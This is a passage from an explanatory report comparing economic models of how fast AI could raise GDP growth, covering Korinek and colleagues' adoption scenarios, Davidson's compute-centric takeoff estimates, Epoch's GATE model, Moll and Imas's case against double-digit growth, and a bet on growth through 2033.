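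| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the middle scenario, AI can do about half of knowledge work, which the economists define broadly as management, professional, sales and office jobs. People use AI for only 40% of that half, so they do about four fifths of knowledge work without it.

The gain in total factor productivity follows the cost-share rule. Labor's share of income is 0.6, and a 57% productivity gain is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, so the middle scenario gives

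0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. GDP rises by much more because firms also add equipment. When AI replaces a worker on a task, a machine has to do the work, and in this scenario the country ends up with 13.8% more capital than it would have without AI. Capital's share of income is 0.4, so the extra equipment adds about 5.5%. Higher unemployment takes a little away.

More than half of the gain therefore depends on how quickly investors can build data centers and other equipment. Korinek and colleagues tested this by making capital harder to obtain, which reduced the GDP gain from 8.3% to 6.4% in the middle scenario and from 32% to 21% in the extreme one.

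### Changing adoption alone

Korinek and colleagues published no run in which only adoption changes, but their equations can be used to calculate one. The table starts from the middle scenario and changes only how fast adoption rises from 10% in mid-2026. For simplicity, it leaves out unemployment and the small effect of AI on the discovery of new ideas, which is why the middle row shows 8.9% instead of the published 8.3%.

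| Adoption at the start of 2030 | When adoption reaches 40% | GDP compared with no AI | GDP growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Early 2034 | +4.3% | 3.4% |
| 40% | Start of 2030 | +8.9% | 5.6% |
| 60% | Late 2028 | +13.8% | 7.8% |

Each extra 20 percentage points of adoption adds 4 to 5 percentage points to GDP. If people used AI for everything it could do in 2030, GDP would be about 25% higher than without AI. On these assumptions, people get less than half of AI's potential value in 2030 because adoption is incomplete.

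The 15% growth in the extreme scenario requires both very capable AI and fast adoption. With the extreme scenario's AI but the modest scenario's adoption, GDP is about 12% higher in 2030 and growth is about 6%. Growth also stays below 10% through 2030 if adoption is fast but AI is only as good as in the middle scenario.

The model can't show whether the gains will arrive suddenly, because its users choose a level of adoption for 2030 and the model connects it to today's level with a smooth S-shaped curve. In the model, firms pay no integration costs and never wait for a better system. The gains accelerate in the extreme scenario because capability, adoption and savings rise together. Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027.

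### Which inputs have data behind them?

The starting values come mostly from measurements, although some required a good deal of judgment. The 2030 values are assumptions.

| Input | Starting value, mid-2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 14% | Tasks for which people were using Anthropic's Claude in late 2025 |
| Adoption | 10% | Official survey of firms, adjusted down because adopters use AI for few tasks |
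| Productivity gain per task | 35% to 57% | Trials and leading firms |
| Autonomy | 50% to 90% | The lower end is close to current use of Claude as a chatbot |

The economists used the range of expert ratings of which tasks language models could do to set capability in 2030. They had less evidence about adoption. They note that people have taken up language models quickly but that earlier technologies spread much more slowly, and they chose values between the two.

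Recent surveys suggest that adoption is close to the middle scenario's pace. On a logistic curve that ends at full adoption, the steepness, k, is 0.23 in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the middle one and 0.74 in the extreme one. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% at the end of 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026, which implies a k of about 0.5. Gallup found that the share of employees who use AI daily rose from 10% to 16% in a year, which also implies a k of about 0.5. But these figures cover a year or less, and neither measures how much of the suitable work people do with AI.

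The savings look high compared with the experimental evidence. The support workers described earlier became 15% more productive, less than half the gain in even the modest scenario. With a 15% gain on each task, the middle scenario would raise total factor productivity by about 1% instead of 3%. AI has improved greatly since that study, so 15% may be too low for 2030, but the larger gains are still a guess about future systems.

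Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. The median respondent expected people to use AI for 40% of the tasks it could do in 2030, and the middle half of answers ran from 22% to 61%, about as wide as the range of the three scenarios. When the economists put each person's answers into the model, the median gain in GDP was 8.6%. The middle scenario therefore matches popular opinion, but the public has no special knowledge of how fast firms will reorganize. Respondents also expected AI to do more of other people's work than of their own. The median knowledge worker expected AI to be able to do tasks that fill 27% of their own working hours by 2030, but knowledge workers' answers about a list of eight tasks implied 71%.

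Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that economists who reviewed the model disagreed about its range of scenarios. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up research. In the extreme scenario, faster discovery adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, which the paper calls a likely lower bound.

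### Models that start from computing power

Other forecasters begin with how quickly AI developers can obtain computing power. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a median estimate of about three years for AI to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them.

He reached it by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" developers need to train the more capable AI, where

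effective compute = quality of software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, with a plausible range from 10 times to 100 million times. Developers would need about eight years to achieve that increase at the pace human investment alone would allow. But AI that can do 20% of cognitive work can also help design chips and write better training software. When he included this feedback and more detailed limits on investment, his central estimate fell to five years. When he let all the uncertain inputs vary, the median was three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

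Davidson counts a task as one that AI can "readily" do if firms would profit from the necessary changes and could make them within a year by prioritizing them. This definition allows for integration, but the model includes no further delay. As soon as AI can readily do a task and there are enough computers to run it, output rises as if every firm had adopted it. Davidson acknowledges that this makes the model's growth rates too high.

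A companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, separately estimates that people will take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%, even if AI's abilities advance that far in three. It attributes the delay to the usual slow spread of new technologies, resistance from workers and organizations that AI would replace, and caution about handing over decisions.

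If automating cognitive work eventually doubles output, spreading the gain over ten years instead of three lowers average growth from 26% a year to 7%. Davidson's rough guess is that output could rise about sixfold with unlimited AI workers and no additional machinery, which would still mean growth of about 20% a year over ten years. A ten-year adoption period keeps average growth below 10% a year only if output eventually rises less than about 2.6-fold.

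*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* models what happens if AI can never do more than a fixed share of tasks, and finds a temporary burst of growth. With a limit of 20%, world growth peaks at 6% a year. With a limit of 40%, it peaks at 12% and stays in double digits for about five years before the tasks AI can't do hold it back. These runs assume immediate adoption, so slower adoption would make the peaks lower and longer.

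In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy, a planner who cares only about people's consumption over time decides how much to invest in research, chips and other equipment. More investment yields more capable AI, which raises output and pays for further investment. The model includes the costs of quickly expanding physical capital such as data centers, but not the costs of connecting AI to a firm's software or retraining its staff.

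Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. With the model's standard settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The model's planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the largest plan then announced.

They then added three frictions. Developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, investors were unsure how much AI could ever automate, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks. Critics replied that the model doesn't include the spread of technology through the economy, and none of the three frictions accounts for it. Potlogea and Ho consider the model better for general lessons than for exact predictions, and conclude that neither skeptics of explosive growth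 nor believers in it have good grounds for certainty.

### The models agree more about growth than about dates

All three models include bottlenecks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in Korinek and colleagues' model and about 0.6 to 0.7 in the other two. These bottlenecks are weaker than those in Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links.

The models also give broadly similar growth for similar amounts of automation, but they reach those amounts at very different times. Growth is 15% when people use AI for 30% of tasks in the extreme scenario, 12% when automation stops at 40% in Davidson's model, and 12% at 40% in GATE with the added frictions. The comparison is loose because the models define tasks differently and two of them cover the whole world.

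| Model | What sets the pace | Delay or cost of putting AI to use |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | Assumed paths for capability, adoption and savings | Adoption takes years, at a pace the user chooses |
| Davidson | Computing power and AI's help with research | Firms must be able to adapt within a year, with no delay after that |
| GATE | Investment in chips and research | Costs of expanding capital, but none for changing how firms work |

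### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively but think the economy will respond with "long and variable lags." They consider growth of 10% or more extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline.

They first argue that annual growth rates make it hard to see how large a change people are predicting. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles an economy in 15 years, while growth of 16.6% a year makes it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. A slow start also means that growth has to be faster later to reach the same level on time. If the economy grows by 2% a year for the first five years, it has to grow by about 6% a year for the next ten to double in 15.

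Moll and Imas accept that a standard growth model can produce double-digit growth, because machines can replace the workers whose limited number normally holds growth back. They argue that this would happen in practice only if five assumptions all held:

1. Firms automate quickly, and in every part of the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap, and not on things that still need people or scarce materials.
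3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

The second assumption fails if people want something because a person provides it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas called such goods and services the "relational sector" and suggested they are what will stay scarce. If an insurer's customers insist on talking to a human adjuster after a fire, AI will not replace that conversation, however cheap or good the technology becomes.

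If each assumption had a 70% chance of holding and the chances were independent, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But the assumptions are probably related, because AI good enough to automate research would also be better at automating office work. The chance of all five holding could therefore be considerably higher.

The fifth assumption may also be stronger than necessary, since the extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with almost no contribution from faster discovery of ideas. AI research still matters in that scenario, though, because Anthropic says AI this capable would probably have to be improving itself. The first assumption seems harder to drop, because slow adoption alone cut growth in the scenario to about 6%.

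### A bet on growth through 2033

Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties agreed in August 2026. Moll and Andrew Ho will pay $240,000 if inflation-adjusted US GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. Otherwise they will receive $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count, and the population figure includes only humans.

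At four-to-one odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who gives such growth more than a 20% chance, so MacAskill and his partners need not think the growth is likely.

The bet tests for a sudden jump in GDP per person more than for large gains over several years. If GDP per person grew by 10% a year for five years, it would rise by 61% in total. That outcome would contradict Moll and Imas's essay, but Moll would still win his bet. In the extreme scenario, he would narrowly lose around the start of 2030, when GDP per person would have risen by about 16% in a year.

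### Could AI do its own integration?

People who expect faster change have a strong argument that the adoption lag should shrink as AI improves. Much of the work of adopting AI is itself knowledge work that AI could increasingly do, such as connecting software, cleaning up data, writing procedures and testing the results.

The insurer that wanted AI for claims intake faced an integration cost of $180,000 and needed 20,000 claims a year to break even. Suppose 80% of that cost is work done at a computer, and AI makes this part 90% cheaper. The total cost falls to about $50,000, and the insurer breaks even at 5,600 claims a year. AI would then be worthwhile for many firms that were previously too small to break even.

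Davidson adds two ways adoption could become sudden. AI companies might withhold their best systems while using them for research, then release one far better than anything firms had seen. Very capable AI might also help overcome barriers to its own use, for example by honestly persuading regulators to let it work on cures for diseases. He thinks AI's effect on the economy might mostly come quite suddenly, after AI has surpassed people. This resembles the "sonic boom" argument, but it involves AI more capable than a drop-in remote worker.

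Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make a broader case for fast growth. A country can't quickly double its human workforce, but it can build more computers to run more AI workers, whose output helps pay for more computers. They examine nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks and slow automation, and conclude that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's, though this doesn't establish that such growth is likely.

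None of the three models includes AI that lowers its own integration cost, so their forecasts don't show how much this effect matters. Programmers connect AI to their own tools easily, which suggests that AI does lower the cost where the obstacle is technical. It helps less where someone has to accept responsibility. In the insurer's case, if the other 20% of the cost is the time managers spend deciding which claims AI may settle, the cost can't fall below $36,000. The delay may shrink even less than the cost if the insurer still has to wait six months for a regulator's approval.

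Even if AI removed every obstacle inside firms, the country would still need enough computers and other equipment. Suppose that in the middle scenario adoption rose from 40% to 100% during 2030. By Korinek and colleagues' equations, again leaving out unemployment, GDP would grow by about 17% that year, enough for MacAskill's side to win the bet. But the capital stock would have to grow by more than a fifth, which would take extra investment worth about 80% of a year's GDP. Without extra capital, the same rise in adoption would add only about 3% to GDP on top of normal growth.

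The model treats all capital alike, so it may overstate how much equipment AI needs. Data centers take a year or two to build, and Davidson expects AI to speed up chip production as well. A jump in 2030 would be much easier if the data centers already existed and firms had been slow to use them.
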